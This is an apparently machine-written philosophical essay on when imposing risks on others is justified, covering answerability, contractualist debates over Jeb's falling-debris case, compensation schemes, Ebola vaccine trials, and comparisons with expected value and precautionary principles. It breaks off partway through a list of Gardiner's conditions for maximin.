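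Not everyone goes as far as Duff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Their ignorance may cast doubt on whether they are morally responsible for the explosion, or at least blameworthy. Duff would still have them answer for it. His view suits new technologies better, because otherwise people would have less to explain if they knew less about what they were releasing.

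### Who is entitled to an answer

Duff holds that people are always responsible *to* somebody. A lecturer answers to students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religious opinions, which are none of their business. In *Relations of Responsibility* (2011), Gardner replies that the ability to explain oneself isn't owed to anyone, since one could explain oneself to a stranger on a bus. But he agrees that people can owe someone an explanation, and that we may ask anyone who demands one what right they have to it.

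Duff and Gardner disagree about where that right comes from. Duff usually bases it on an existing relationship, such as being fellow citizens, or host and guest. Gardner doubts that one is necessary. He thinks he should stop at a red light because driving or cycling through it is dangerous, whether he is in Oxford, Russia or Chile. Gardner is discussing the authority of criminal law, but his view makes more sense of risks that cross borders. The makers of CFCs had no relationship with the people of Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, where the ozone hole sometimes passes overhead, but endangering them was enough to entitle them to an answer.

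Stephen Darwall, whom Hayenhjelm cites, explains why a question from the person affected is special. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. A bystander can point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who could help a reason to do so. You can also demand that the person move, because it is your foot and they owe it to you. Similarly, a company that has satisfied its shareholders and its regulator may still owe its neighbours an answer.

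People put at risk can ask for an explanation even if they escaped injury. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman and tells her the next morning. She can surely demand to know why. Everyone who lives beside a badly run chemical plant can demand an explanation too, including those it never makes ill.

### "I never thought this would affect you"

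Pulse oximeters clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. They tend to read too high on dark skin. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues studied hospital patients whose readings looked acceptable, at 92 to 96 percent. About 12 percent of the Black patients actually had dangerously low oxygen, compared with about 4 percent of the white patients. Researchers had reported a similar problem as early as 1990.

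Suppose a manufacturer told one of these patients that it had never thought about dark skin. On Gardner's account, this is an excuse only if the manufacturer had good reason to believe that skin colour made no difference. A manufacturer that had tested the device mostly on white volunteers would have had no such reason.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, the philosopher Angela Smith (2012) explains why we can be answerable for overlooking people. She holds that we are answerable for whatever it makes sense to ask us to justify. That excludes our height but includes much of what we fail to notice, because what we notice generally reflects what we think is important. By choosing those volunteers, the manufacturer would have shown whose readings it considered important.

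Angela Smith is replying to David Shoemaker, whose 2011 article with the same main title distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Smith thinks accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to other people. Whoever is right, Shoemaker's distinction shows why "I never thought this would affect you" is such a bad answer. Someone who says it admits to poor judgement and also tells the patient that nobody had him in mind.

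"We did not know you were at risk" can be a fair answer to a group when nobody could have known. Before 1974, the makers of CFCs could have truthfully said this to the people of Punta Arenas.

### An answer people ought to accept

An acceptable answer isn't simply one that people accept. Some bereaved parents will never accept even a good explanation, and a clever lawyer may persuade others to accept a bad one. Gardner thinks that if we give a good account of ourselves and others can't see that, it is their problem, and that persuading people with inadequate reasons is a hollow victory. But people who impose risks can't be the only judges of their own reasons.

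Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, offers a standard between the two. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer sets out two rules for deciding what is reasonable. People can object only on behalf of a single person, so we can't add up small complaints to outweigh a large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose we could spare ten million people slight discomfort by killing Bob. Killing him would be wrong, because he would lose his life and nobody else has more than a slight discomfort to complain of.

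Contractualists base objections on the reasons anyone in a certain position would normally have, such as wanting to keep their limbs, so the objections don't have to come from actual people. This suits the explanation condition, because at T1 we may know what positions people will be in without knowing who will be in them.

### Jeb and the falling debris

Contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's positions before or after a risk's outcome is known. Endörfer tests the two views on a case he takes from Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He loses an arm when a piece falls off an aeroplane. Ten million people live as he does, getting nothing from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being injured in this way, so the expected number of injuries is ten.

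Ex ante contractualists consider everyone's position before the outcome is known. On this view, Jeb's complaint is about a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, which is tiny compared with a passenger's complaint about never being allowed to fly, so flying is permissible. Ex post contractualists consider the positions people can be expected to end up in. About ten people will be severely injured, and although nobody knows who they are, each has a complaint about a whole injury. Each of these complaints outweighs a passenger's complaint about losing the benefits of flying, so it seems we should ban air travel.

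The term "ex post" can mislead because here it refers to the result people could have expected at T1, not to what actually happens. Even if no debris ever fell, the ten complaints would still have counted when the decision was made.

Endörfer gives full weight only to foreseeable harms. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it, which he takes to mean that at least one person will almost certainly suffer it. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63 percent, as it was for the chemical in the river. The harm in Jeb's case is foreseeable by either standard, because with ten expected injuries the chance of at least one is about 99.995 percent.

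### Half a million dollars or fifty cents

Both kinds of contractualist can support compensation. For an ex ante contractualist, compensation improves the prospects of everyone on the ground, so they can reject a rule that allows flying without it if it is available at no great cost. An ex post contractualist can support it because it reduces the burden on those who are hurt, and if it reduces that burden enough, the passengers have the stronger complaint and flying becomes permissible.

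Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists still can't explain why Jeb should get the money he needs. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for his injury. These are four ways of paying:

| Scheme | Jeb receives | Each uninjured person receives | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the injured | $500,000 | nothing | $5 million |
| Pay everyone at risk | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Do both | $500,000.50 | $0.50 | $10 million |
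| Pay everyone at risk double | $1 | $1 | $10 million |

Before any debris falls, the first two schemes are both worth fifty cents on average to each person on the ground. Someone who cares only about the average has no reason to reject the second scheme, and would prefer it to the first if its payment rose to 51 cents. Offering both kinds of payment doesn't help, because the fourth scheme is worth as much on average as the third. But it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already had his fifty cents. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

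An ex ante contractualist might reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whether or not anyone wronged him. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty only gets Jeb to a hospital, it leaves him far worse off than he could easily have been. If it requires replacing the $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and no longer have to ban flying. The ex ante view then loses its main advantage, that it forbids less.

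Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the large payment if they are hurt. Endörfer thinks we could overcome this by paying everyone more in advance, for example $10,000 each. That would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of a hundred million passengers, compared with five cents each if only the injured were paid. A passenger could reasonably object to paying that much. But most people would probably accept far less than $10,000 to give up a one-in-a-million chance of a payment, and if a few dollars would be enough, the callousness objection stands.

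### Does the ex post view forbid too much?

Critics of the ex post view say it would forbid much of ordinary life, because almost any useful activity will seriously injure somebody if enough people take part. Endörfer replies that the critics have mostly overlooked compensation, and that people who are injured no longer have the strongest complaint if they are compensated enough.

He doesn't think payment makes everything permissible. Nobody may load five of a gun's six chambers and fire it at a stranger's legs, even if they would pay in full for the wound, because people can reject such treatment whatever loss it causes them. The people who would have to pay can also object if the cost is too high.

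Nobody can compensate a person for dying, but the ex post view doesn't always ban an activity that kills someone. Suppose ambulances that run red lights kill one person, but two patients would die if they had to stop. The complaints on both sides are equally serious, and many contractualists would let the larger number break the tie. Ambulances may therefore run red lights in an emergency, but not to deliver medicine for a cold.

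That leaves cases in which some people die and nobody on the other side loses anything comparable. If the debris killed Jeb instead of taking his arm, Endörfer thinks we should stop flying over him unless there is a special justification. He suggests that we should perhaps also reject speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths, and refuse building permits unless the precautions are good enough that we expect no worker to die. This is very demanding. Several hundred construction workers die in the European Union every year, so applying the permit rule to the whole industry might stop nearly all building.

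A rule applied to each house separately would stop almost no building, since a death on any particular site is unlikely. The result therefore depends on whether we assess the risk by house, firm or industry. Endörfer considers general rules for whole activities. Such rules prevent a firm from dividing its work into pieces that each look harmless, but they also mean that one careful builder may have to stop because of how many others are building.

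### Which view fits a condition about T3?

The explanation condition is about what people could say at T3 to those affected, some of whom will have lost an arm. "Your chance was only one in a million" is a poor answer to Jeb if the airlines knew that about ten people would be hit. The condition therefore fits the ex post view better. It doesn't introduce hindsight bias if people work out the likely complaints from what they know at T1.

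But an ex ante reason can sometimes be a good answer even to the person who lost. Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, discusses three vaccination schemes that Scanlon adapts from Johann Frick. In each, 5 percent of people remain unprotected, catch the disease and die:

1. The vaccine works only for an identifiable 95 percent of the population, and everyone gets a dose anyway.
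2. Each dose has a 95 percent chance of working, and nobody can find out in advance whose will fail.
3. A randomly chosen 95 percent get a perfect vaccine, and the rest get a placebo.

Scanlon thinks that under the second scheme we can truthfully tell each person, even those who will die, that we reduced their risk. We can't say this to the 5 percent under the first scheme, because we knew the vaccine would do nothing for them. Scanlon thinks the third scheme also fails to protect those who get the placebo. Stemplowska doubts that the third scheme is worse than the second, since under both everyone starts with a 95 percent chance of protection.

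Nobody can tell Jeb that air travel reduced any of his risks. He was exposed entirely for other people's benefit, so he needs a different answer, such as that the planes were properly maintained, that flight paths avoided houses where possible, and that he will get enough money to live well with one arm. On the best reading of the condition, risk-takers must have an answer for those who end up worst off, and "this was a good gamble for you" counts as one if it is true. That answer is much less convincing if the risk-taker could have found out at T1 for whom the gamble was bad and didn't try.

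### Can people consent to a large project?

One of the best answers to someone who has suffered harm is that they agreed to the risk. A doctor can say this to a patient who joined a drug trial, but Hansson argues that informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine to large projects. A patient can refuse treatment without stopping anyone else's, but if a dam needed the consent of everyone affected, one neighbour could block it for all of them. If a project affects 10,000 people and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, the chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005 percent. Few large projects would get built, including those that would make people safer.

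Hansson adds that nobody can list everyone a project will affect. Consent also comes too late, since it only lets people accept or refuse a finished plan, and they may need a say in which plans get drawn up.

Individual consent requires that each person have a veto. A majority vote can override the people most at risk. In a national vote on air travel, for example, the passengers might outvote Jeb and the others on the ground every time. Telling Jeb that most people wanted air travel would explain why it happened, but not why it was fair to him.

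Some procedures produce a better answer. Finnish municipalities have the right to refuse a nuclear facility on their land. In 2000, the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept an underground store for spent nuclear fuel. A resident who opposed the store did not consent, but the developers can tell her that the people who would live beside it decided separately from those who would only use the electricity, and that they could have said no. That shows respect for her, though if the store leaked and made her ill, she would still be entitled to know why the developers had thought it safe.

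People who can't stop a project can sometimes avoid its dangers. Scanlon describes a city that has to remove toxic waste. It fences the site and warns residents to stay indoors, but one of them, whom he calls Curious, climbs the fence because the warning has made her want to look. Scanlon thinks she has no complaint about her exposure if she had a good enough opportunity to avoid it. Stemplowska objects that the city may know that warnings attract some people, in which case it can hardly claim to have protected them. "You were warned" is a fair answer to most adults, but planners who expect many people to ignore a warning should plan for that. Jeb could not have dodged the debris, so a warning would not be a fair answer to him.

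### People who can't question us yet

The designers of the nuclear waste store at Eurajoki have to plan for around 100,000 years, so many of the people who might want an explanation for it don't exist yet. They can't vote on it now, and its builders won't be there to answer them. But we can anticipate some of their questions, because whoever lives there will want clean water and will want to know what is under the ground. The builders can leave records and warnings, though they can't be sure anyone will be able to read them.

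Like Jeb, these people bear a risk from something that mainly benefited others. The store's builders have a good answer for them, because the waste already existed and burying it deep in rock was probably safer for them than leaving it in pools on the surface. To justify making the waste, earlier generations would also need to explain why their electricity was worth the burden.

A contractualist can ask what anyone living near the buried waste would have reason to reject, whoever they turn out to be. The question applies even though our decision affects who will exist. As the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out, large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries most of the people alive would never have existed under a different policy. If a leak makes one of them ill, our decision doesn't seem to have made her worse off than she would otherwise have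 been, and some might say she therefore has no complaint. That can't be a good answer, because we could give it however carelessly we had buried the waste.

### When values have changed

People may judge a project at T3 by values that few held at T1. In 1913, the United States Congress allowed San Francisco to dam the Hetch Hetchy Valley in Yosemite National Park for water. Many more people defend wild valleys now. Under Hansson's procedure, people judge by the values they hold when they decide, so they don't have to guess how morality will change. But this seems too easy, because it would let them dismiss any objection they didn't already share.

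A reasonable middle course is to take seriously the objections that a minority is already making. The naturalist John Muir campaigned against the dam for years, so its supporters could not have told later generations that nobody objected at the time. They could have said that they had heard his objections and decided that the city needed the water more, which is an answer even if people today disagree with it.

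Values can also change in a project's favour, sometimes because of the project. People who grow up with heavy traffic, for example, may come to regard road deaths as normal. If people's acceptance of an answer at T3 were enough, anyone could meet the condition by introducing a technology that made its victims less inclined to complain. This is another reason to ask what people ought to accept, and to give less weight to approval that the project itself has produced.

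### When nobody is left to ask

The explanation condition cannot require an answer only for those who survive. Suppose a team plans an experiment that has a small chance of killing everyone on Earth. Under that reading, the experiment would pass, because if the worst happened, nobody would be left to ask for an explanation. An experiment that might kill half of humanity would fail, because the other half would want to know why. The team could then make a bad plan acceptable by making it deadlier, which is absurd.

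Having an answer is different from giving one, and it is a mistake to confuse the two. If everyone is dead, nobody can give or receive an answer, so the duty to give one lapses. But the condition applies at T1, when the team must already have reasons that those it endangers ought to accept.

Most theories of answerability support this. Angela Smith thinks someone can be answerable even if nobody is in a position to ask, as long as the question would make sense. Gardner thinks we address our reasons to the world at large, and that how good they are doesn't depend on whether they persuade anyone. In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Zimmerman (2016) rejects the view that responsibility consists in answerability, and denies that it depends on a moral community. If he is right, the team would be no less responsible if everyone else died.

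Duff's view that we are always responsible to somebody applies before the experiment, even though it looks the least helpful. At that point there are billions of people the team could be responsible to, who are entitled to ask why it wants to risk their lives. Hayenhjelm also observes that people can end up with no excuse that they could accept themselves. The members of the team can ask now whether they would have such an excuse.

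The condition doesn't forbid every risk of this kind. Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill everyone unless a mission deflects it, and the mission has a one-in-ten chance of making the asteroid arrive sooner. Those who launch the mission can tell each person beforehand that it is their only chance of survival. That explanation is still a good one if the mission fails and nobody is left to hear it. A team that risked everyone's life to win a scientific prize could not offer a comparable explanation.

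## When the three conditions conflict

The three conditions are often met or failed together. Hayenhjelm observes that if people can fully repair a harm, they usually have some control over it, and others will often excuse them. If they can neither control nor repair a harm, they will also struggle to justify having risked it. She therefore thinks the hard limit on responsible risk-taking most likely lies at genuine losses, which usually have neither a remedy nor a good excuse.

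She adds that the conditions could also conflict. Some risky activity might be so important that others would hold us to account for not pursuing it, even if we couldn't guarantee staying in control. She offers no rule for such conflicts, so the cases and rules below go beyond her text.

### How the conditions come apart

| Case | Can people control it? | Could they repair the harm? | Could they explain it? |
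|---|---|---|---|
| Careful surgery with the patient's consent | Yes | Not if the patient dies | Yes |
| An insured firework display | Not fully | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly dosing people, with an antidote at hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| An untested vaccine in a lethal epidemic | Not fully | Not if it kills or disables | Yes |

Each verdict depends on the details. The firework display, for example, meets the repair condition only if the organisers keep the crowd far enough back that a stray rocket might burn a roof but could not blind someone.

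A surgeon can justify a dangerous operation by pointing to the patient's consent, but people who benefit from someone else's lack of options can't always justify the risk that way. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, compares a patient who will die without a dangerous operation with a worker who breathes toxic fumes because his family has no other income. Both may be choosing rationally, but the surgeon didn't create the patient's predicament, while the employer could have made the factory safer.

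Suppose a researcher slips a drug into an office's coffee to study its effects, with doctors and an antidote in the next room, and everyone recovers. Hayenhjelm, in her paper on compensation, distinguishes the wrong of exposing people to a risk from the wrong of harming some of them. The researcher wronged everyone who drank the coffee by exposing them to a risk, and having the antidote ready didn't entitle her to do that.

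The vaccine is the hardest case because it fails two conditions but still seems right to many people. *Protected to death* (Gomes, de la Fuente-Núñez and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 caused an estimated 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths, and that there was no approved vaccine or treatment. In August 2014, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) decided that doctors could use unregistered products that had done well in laboratory and animal studies. *A Systematic Review of Ebola Treatment Trials* lists some of the requirements attached to this decision, including informed consent, freedom of choice, transparency and community involvement. Meeting these requirements could not repair a death from the vaccine, but it would help those who gave it explain their decision to the bereaved.

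### Conflicts between pairs of conditions

**Openness and control.** In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Outsiders wanted the details to judge the work, but those details could also help someone make the virus. In December, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods. The following March, after seeing revised papers, it supported publication, though its vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6.

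A journal can publish withheld methods later but can't take back what it has printed, so in doubtful cases there is a good reason to wait. Withholding experimental methods also conflicts less with answerability than it seems to. People who ask why a laboratory endangered them don't need those methods, because they mostly want to know what the work was for, how dangerous it was, and whether there was a safer way to learn the same thing. Independent experts can study the methods in private and report publicly on whether the laboratory's answers are true. This check fails if all the experts are flu researchers who already believe that such experiments are worthwhile.

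Repair can conflict with control when people try to repair one harm by doing something else that is risky. The giant African snail, brought to French Polynesia as food, became a serious pest. In 1977, officials released a predatory snail on the island of Moorea to eat it. The predator instead ate the island's native tree snails, which vanished from the wild within about ten years. Zoos kept some of the native species alive.

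Anyone who counts on a remedy should check whether it also meets the three conditions. An antidote with known side effects probably meets them, but releasing a second species to control one introduced earlier probably would not. Steigleder thinks we may have to accept stronger measures than necessary to prevent a catastrophe, unless those measures could cause one themselves.

Limiting who holds a dangerous material can improve control but weaken accountability. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the smallpox virus. The virus is easier to guard in two places than in many, but everyone else has to rely on two governments that know far more about their stocks than outsiders do. The governments may have good reasons for keeping the virus, but they have less need to justify keeping it if few people can challenge them.

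One solution is to let only a few people start a dangerous project but allow many to stop it. Suppose an overseer has a 70 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project and a 5 percent chance of mistakenly stopping a safe one. If any of three such overseers can stop a project, and they judge independently, the chance of stopping a dangerous one rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97 percent. The chance of stopping a safe one also rises, to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 percent. Stopping more safe projects is worth it to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent a burnt roof.

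A company that meets the repair condition by waiting until it can pay for any injuries may leave people without something they urgently need. During the Ebola epidemic, three ethics committees strongly recommended that a trial of the drug favipiravir admit pregnant women. According to Gomes and colleagues, the trial couldn't admit them because its sponsors couldn't get insurance for them.

Governments can sometimes remove this obstacle. In 1976, American experts feared a swine flu pandemic, but insurers refused to cover the makers of the vaccine. Congress made the federal government liable instead, and more than 40 million people were soon vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme after about ten weeks because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, in roughly one recipient in 100,000. The pandemic never came, and public money had solved the problem of repair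 without making the programme a good idea. Still, Steigleder seems right that society should act as the insurer when everyone benefits from a risky practice and only a few suffer the losses.

### Four ways to decide

We could treat each condition as a veto, rank the conditions, weigh them against each other, or absolutely forbid only risks that fail all three. The vaccine and the secret dosing are a good test of these approaches, because most people would allow the vaccine and forbid the secret dosing.

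| Rule | Untested vaccine | Secret dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition is a veto | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ranked, with control first | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ranked, with explanation first | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Weighed equally | Comes out worse | Comes out better |
| Only failing all three is a bar | Not barred | Not barred |

One rule treats each condition as a veto, so a risk that fails any of them is forbidden. Hayenhjelm's wording is closest to this rule, since she says we should impose only risks that we can control, repair and explain. Taken strictly, the rule forbids the vaccine and any operation that might kill the patient. We could permit the vaccine by requiring only as much control and repair as anyone could manage in an epidemic, but then a company could meet the conditions by choosing a project so dangerous that nobody could do much to control it or repair the harm.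 Hayenhjelm allows exceptions on solid grounds, even for genuine losses, so she probably doesn't intend an unbreakable veto.

A strict ranking of the three conditions uses the lower ones only to break ties. If control or repair comes first, the researcher with the coffee does better than the doctors with the vaccine, which is absurd. Putting explanation first gives the right answer in both cases, but then even a slight advantage in explanation overrides control and repair. Suppose a health ministry could defend either of two vaccination plans, but has a slightly better answer for the first because it consulted more villages. The ranking would favour the first plan even if only the second had doctors on hand and a way of stopping quickly.

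A plan without doctors would be harder to explain, which suggests that explanation isn't really separate from the other two conditions.

If all three conditions count equally, the dosing ranks above the vaccine because it meets two of them and the vaccine meets only one. We could give explanation more weight until the vaccine ranks higher, but we would then be choosing the weights to fit an answer we already had. There may also be no correct weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes David Wiggins, who calls two values incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across all the situations where we have to choose between them. For example, we might accept slightly less control in exchange for a much better explanation in a vaccine trial but not in a nuclear power station.

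We can't avoid the problem by simply counting the conditions on which one plan is better than another. Suppose a ministry ranks three ways of giving the vaccine:

| Plan | Control | Repair | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army clinics | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Private hospitals | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Village clinics | Worst | Middle | Best |

Army clinics beat private hospitals on control and explanation. Private hospitals beat village clinics on control and repair. But village clinics beat army clinics on repair and explanation, so whichever plan the ministry picks, another is better on two of the three conditions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable requirements. To break this cycle, the ministry has to judge how much better one plan is than another, which it often doesn't know.

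A rule that bars a risk only when all three conditions fail allows the vaccine and bars the worst cases, such as an uncontrollable experiment that risks everyone's life for a prize. But it also allows the dosing, and it allows a project that might wipe out a species as long as someone has reasonable control over the project.

Steigleder defends a similar but more careful rule. He generally permits a risk if the person imposing it can control it, or if the possible harm is modest or almost fully compensable. Any other risk needs a special justification, such as that the people at risk agreed to it, that it protects someone's more important rights, or that it belongs to a practice that spares everyone greater risks. To close both gaps, he excludes from the general permission acts that are certain to violate someone's rights, such as the dosing, and possible catastrophes, even if they look controllable.

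The most promising approach may be to require an explanation in every case and to treat missing control or repair as something that needs explaining. The researcher has no answer for the people she dosed, so she is not allowed to go ahead, however good her antidote is. The doctors can say that the disease was likely to kill, that there was nothing better, that people chose freely, and that they were ready to stop and to treat side effects. If they could have arranged for treatment and didn't bother, they no longer have an adequate answer. The danger is that clever people can explain almost anything to themselves. Strict limits on genuine losses, and a rule that somebody else must check the explanation, would make the approach safer.

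### The cost of refraining

If we can owe people an explanation for not taking a risk, perhaps refraining has to meet the three conditions too. Officials who withhold the vaccine can't control the epidemic or bring back the people it kills, so they fail the conditions of control and repair, as do officials who use it. If failing any one condition ruled out a choice, both choices would be forbidden.

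One could reply that the conditions apply only to people who impose risks, and that officials who withhold a vaccine merely allow a harm that the virus causes. This difference matters. Steigleder places the burden of justification on those who act, because they can decide whether to act, while the people affected are exposed to the results of that decision. Requiring everyone to repair every harm they could have prevented would also be far too demanding. People who decide not to study medicine, for example, don't owe compensation to the patients they might have saved.

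Some people and organizations, such as a health minister or a company that owns the only doses of a vaccine, have to answer for doing nothing. They may not owe the same repair as someone who caused the harm, but they need a good reason for not acting.

Sponsors of the Ebola trials often had no good reason to give the pregnant women they excluded. According to Gomes and colleagues, every drug and vaccine trial in the affected countries excluded pregnant women, some without giving a reason and others because the product might harm the fetus. In two earlier outbreaks, the disease had killed 89 and 93 percent of infected pregnant women, and none of their newborns had lived beyond 19 days. Protecting the fetus is a very poor reason to give a woman who already has Ebola. It is a somewhat better reason to give a healthy woman who wants the vaccine, since she may never catch the disease, but WHO's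 ethics committee rejected it in her case too.

The committee then had to choose between approving the trials at once and holding out until they admitted pregnant women, which might have delayed the trials indefinitely. It approved them. One vaccine trial turned away 42 pregnant women, while more than 20 others received the vaccine because the trial didn't require a pregnancy test. Data from the epidemic later put the death rate among infected pregnant women at 55 percent, not significantly different from the rate for women in general. This weakened the case for giving pregnant women priority but didn't justify excluding them.

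People who override one duty to meet another may still owe something to those they let down. *What Do We Have to Lose?* calls the distress of leaving a duty unfulfilled "moral residue". The distress matters less than what people do about it. Here, the sponsors could have followed up the women who received the vaccine unknowingly, so that doctors would know more next time. Médecins Sans Frontières offered pregnant women some experimental treatments outside the trials.

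### When there is a duty to take the risk

The difference between causing and allowing harm matters less when the same people face both dangers and can choose between them. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district where the epidemic will kill 2 percent of them. A vaccine has an even chance of working, and would prevent all 200 deaths if it did. It would save 100 lives on average, so it would have to kill one recipient in 100 to cancel the benefit. If it were that dangerous, the chance that 300 volunteers would all survive it would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A trial in which all 300 survived would therefore be fairly good evidence that vaccination is the better bet, at least if any deaths from the vaccine would happen quickly. If the epidemic were going to kill only 2 people in the district, the vaccine would have to be a hundred times safer, and equally good evidence would take about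 30,000 volunteers.

The difference matters much more if one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Steigleder thinks a parent speeding through traffic to get a badly injured child to hospital may break the speed limit only as far as they can still control the danger to others. He accepts that a very good chance of saving someone might in theory justify imposing a smaller risk of serious harm on others. But he limits this to emergencies, and wouldn't let a society permanently endanger one group just to help another.

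It is easier to show that people may take a risk than that they must. Singh (2015), in *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, argues for allowing urgent access to unapproved products when people face death or irreversible illness and nothing else works. A duty seems to need more, such as a special responsibility for the people in danger and good evidence that acting is better for them than waiting. The importance of the activity isn't enough to create a duty, nor is the fact that a rival would do it anyway. Doctors may have a duty to offer a vaccine even if no one has a duty to accept it.

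Those who take the risk also have to learn from it. *Ebola, epidemics, and ethics* reports that six patients received the experimental drug ZMapp and two of them died. Six was far too few to show whether the drug had helped or harmed them, and the article warns that doctors may never find out if they keep using drugs without controls. The WHO panel therefore said that researchers had "a moral duty" to test the products in the best possible trials, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. When a trial can't start immediately, WHO's later rules for emergency use require ethical approval, measures to reduce the risk, careful monitoring and prompt sharing of results, according to *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies*. These steps give doctors some of the control they lack at the start.

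People can also prevent many of these conflicts. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that moral dilemmas often result from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets. Scientists identified the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, after an outbreak in Uganda in 2007. When it caused another outbreak in 2026, there was still no approved vaccine (Zieba, *3 new Ebola vaccines are being fast-tracked amid the current outbreak*, June 2026). A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo vaccinated its first participant on 26 October (Epicentre, *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC*, 2026). In November, expert groups recommended adding two more candidates, which would be the first vaccines designed specifically against this virus to be tested during an outbreak (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial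 as treatment research advances*, 2026).

Researchers could have done the early safety tests between outbreaks, and governments could have agreed in advance who would pay for injuries. It is hard to say who should answer for the delay, because no single company or government had clearly taken on the job.

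## What the three conditions add to other standards for risk

Companies already test their products, insure against accidents and justify themselves to regulators, and there are already several theories of which risks are acceptable. Do the control, repair and explanation conditions add anything? Hayenhjelm argues that they give people three distinct kinds of reasons for or against taking a risk. She doesn't test this claim against rival standards in detail, but we can do so by applying her conditions and the rival standards to the same case.

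Suppose a country has to choose between two technologies. Option A saves 1,000 lives a year, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster that kills a million people. Option B saves 600 lives a year and can't cause such a disaster.

### Expected value

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. If we count only lives, A's disaster takes 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 lives a year on average. A's expected value is therefore 1,000 − 100 = 900 lives a year and B's is 600, so someone who maximises expected value chooses A.

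Governments do something similar in cost-benefit analysis. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, scientists estimate the outcomes and their likelihood. Analysts then put a price on each outcome, based on what people would pay for it or accept as compensation, and look for the policy with the highest expected net benefit.

This approach fully counts the 400 people a year whom A would save and B would not. They are easy to forget because nobody will ever know who they were. The approach also shows how accurate the estimate has to be. A is the better choice as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below 400/1,000,000, or 1 in 2,500, so the estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be almost four times too low without changing the decision.

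Some defenders of expected value argue that it already includes caution, because we can count a very large loss as worse than the sum of its parts. Losing a whole city may be worse than losing the same number of people one by one over centuries. If each death in the disaster counts for more than four ordinary deaths, B is the better option.

### The precautionary principle

The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not put off cost-effective measures just because the science isn't fully certain. In our case, this means nobody could dismiss the disaster because it is unproven, but it doesn't require the country to choose B.

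The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. This counts heavily against A, but choosing B leaves 400 people a year to die, which is surely a threat to health as well.

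Critics of the precautionary principle say that its weak form is trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong form is incoherent, since precautions can themselves do harm. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Critics who call the weak form trivial underrate how often people have used a lack of proof as a reason to delay precautions, as with asbestos.

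To answer the second, Steel requires anyone who applies the principle to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also requires that the same version of the principle not count against the precaution it recommends, and that we choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Suppose we set the threshold for harm at 100,000 deaths in one event. B can't cause that, so the principle now counts only against A. If engineers could make the disaster impossible with a safeguard that cut A's benefit to 900 lives a year, we should build the safer A instead of B. This removes the contradiction, but whoever chose 100,000 has also decided that 400 deaths a year, or 16,000 over four decades, don't trigger the principle.

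A third form, the maximin rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its worst year A saves 1,000 people and kills a million, a net loss of 999,000, while B still saves 600. The rule favours B, but it would do so even if B saved only one life a year, or if A's chance of disaster were one in a trillion.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

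1. We have no reliable probabilities.
2. We care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects could turn out unacceptably badly.
4. The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

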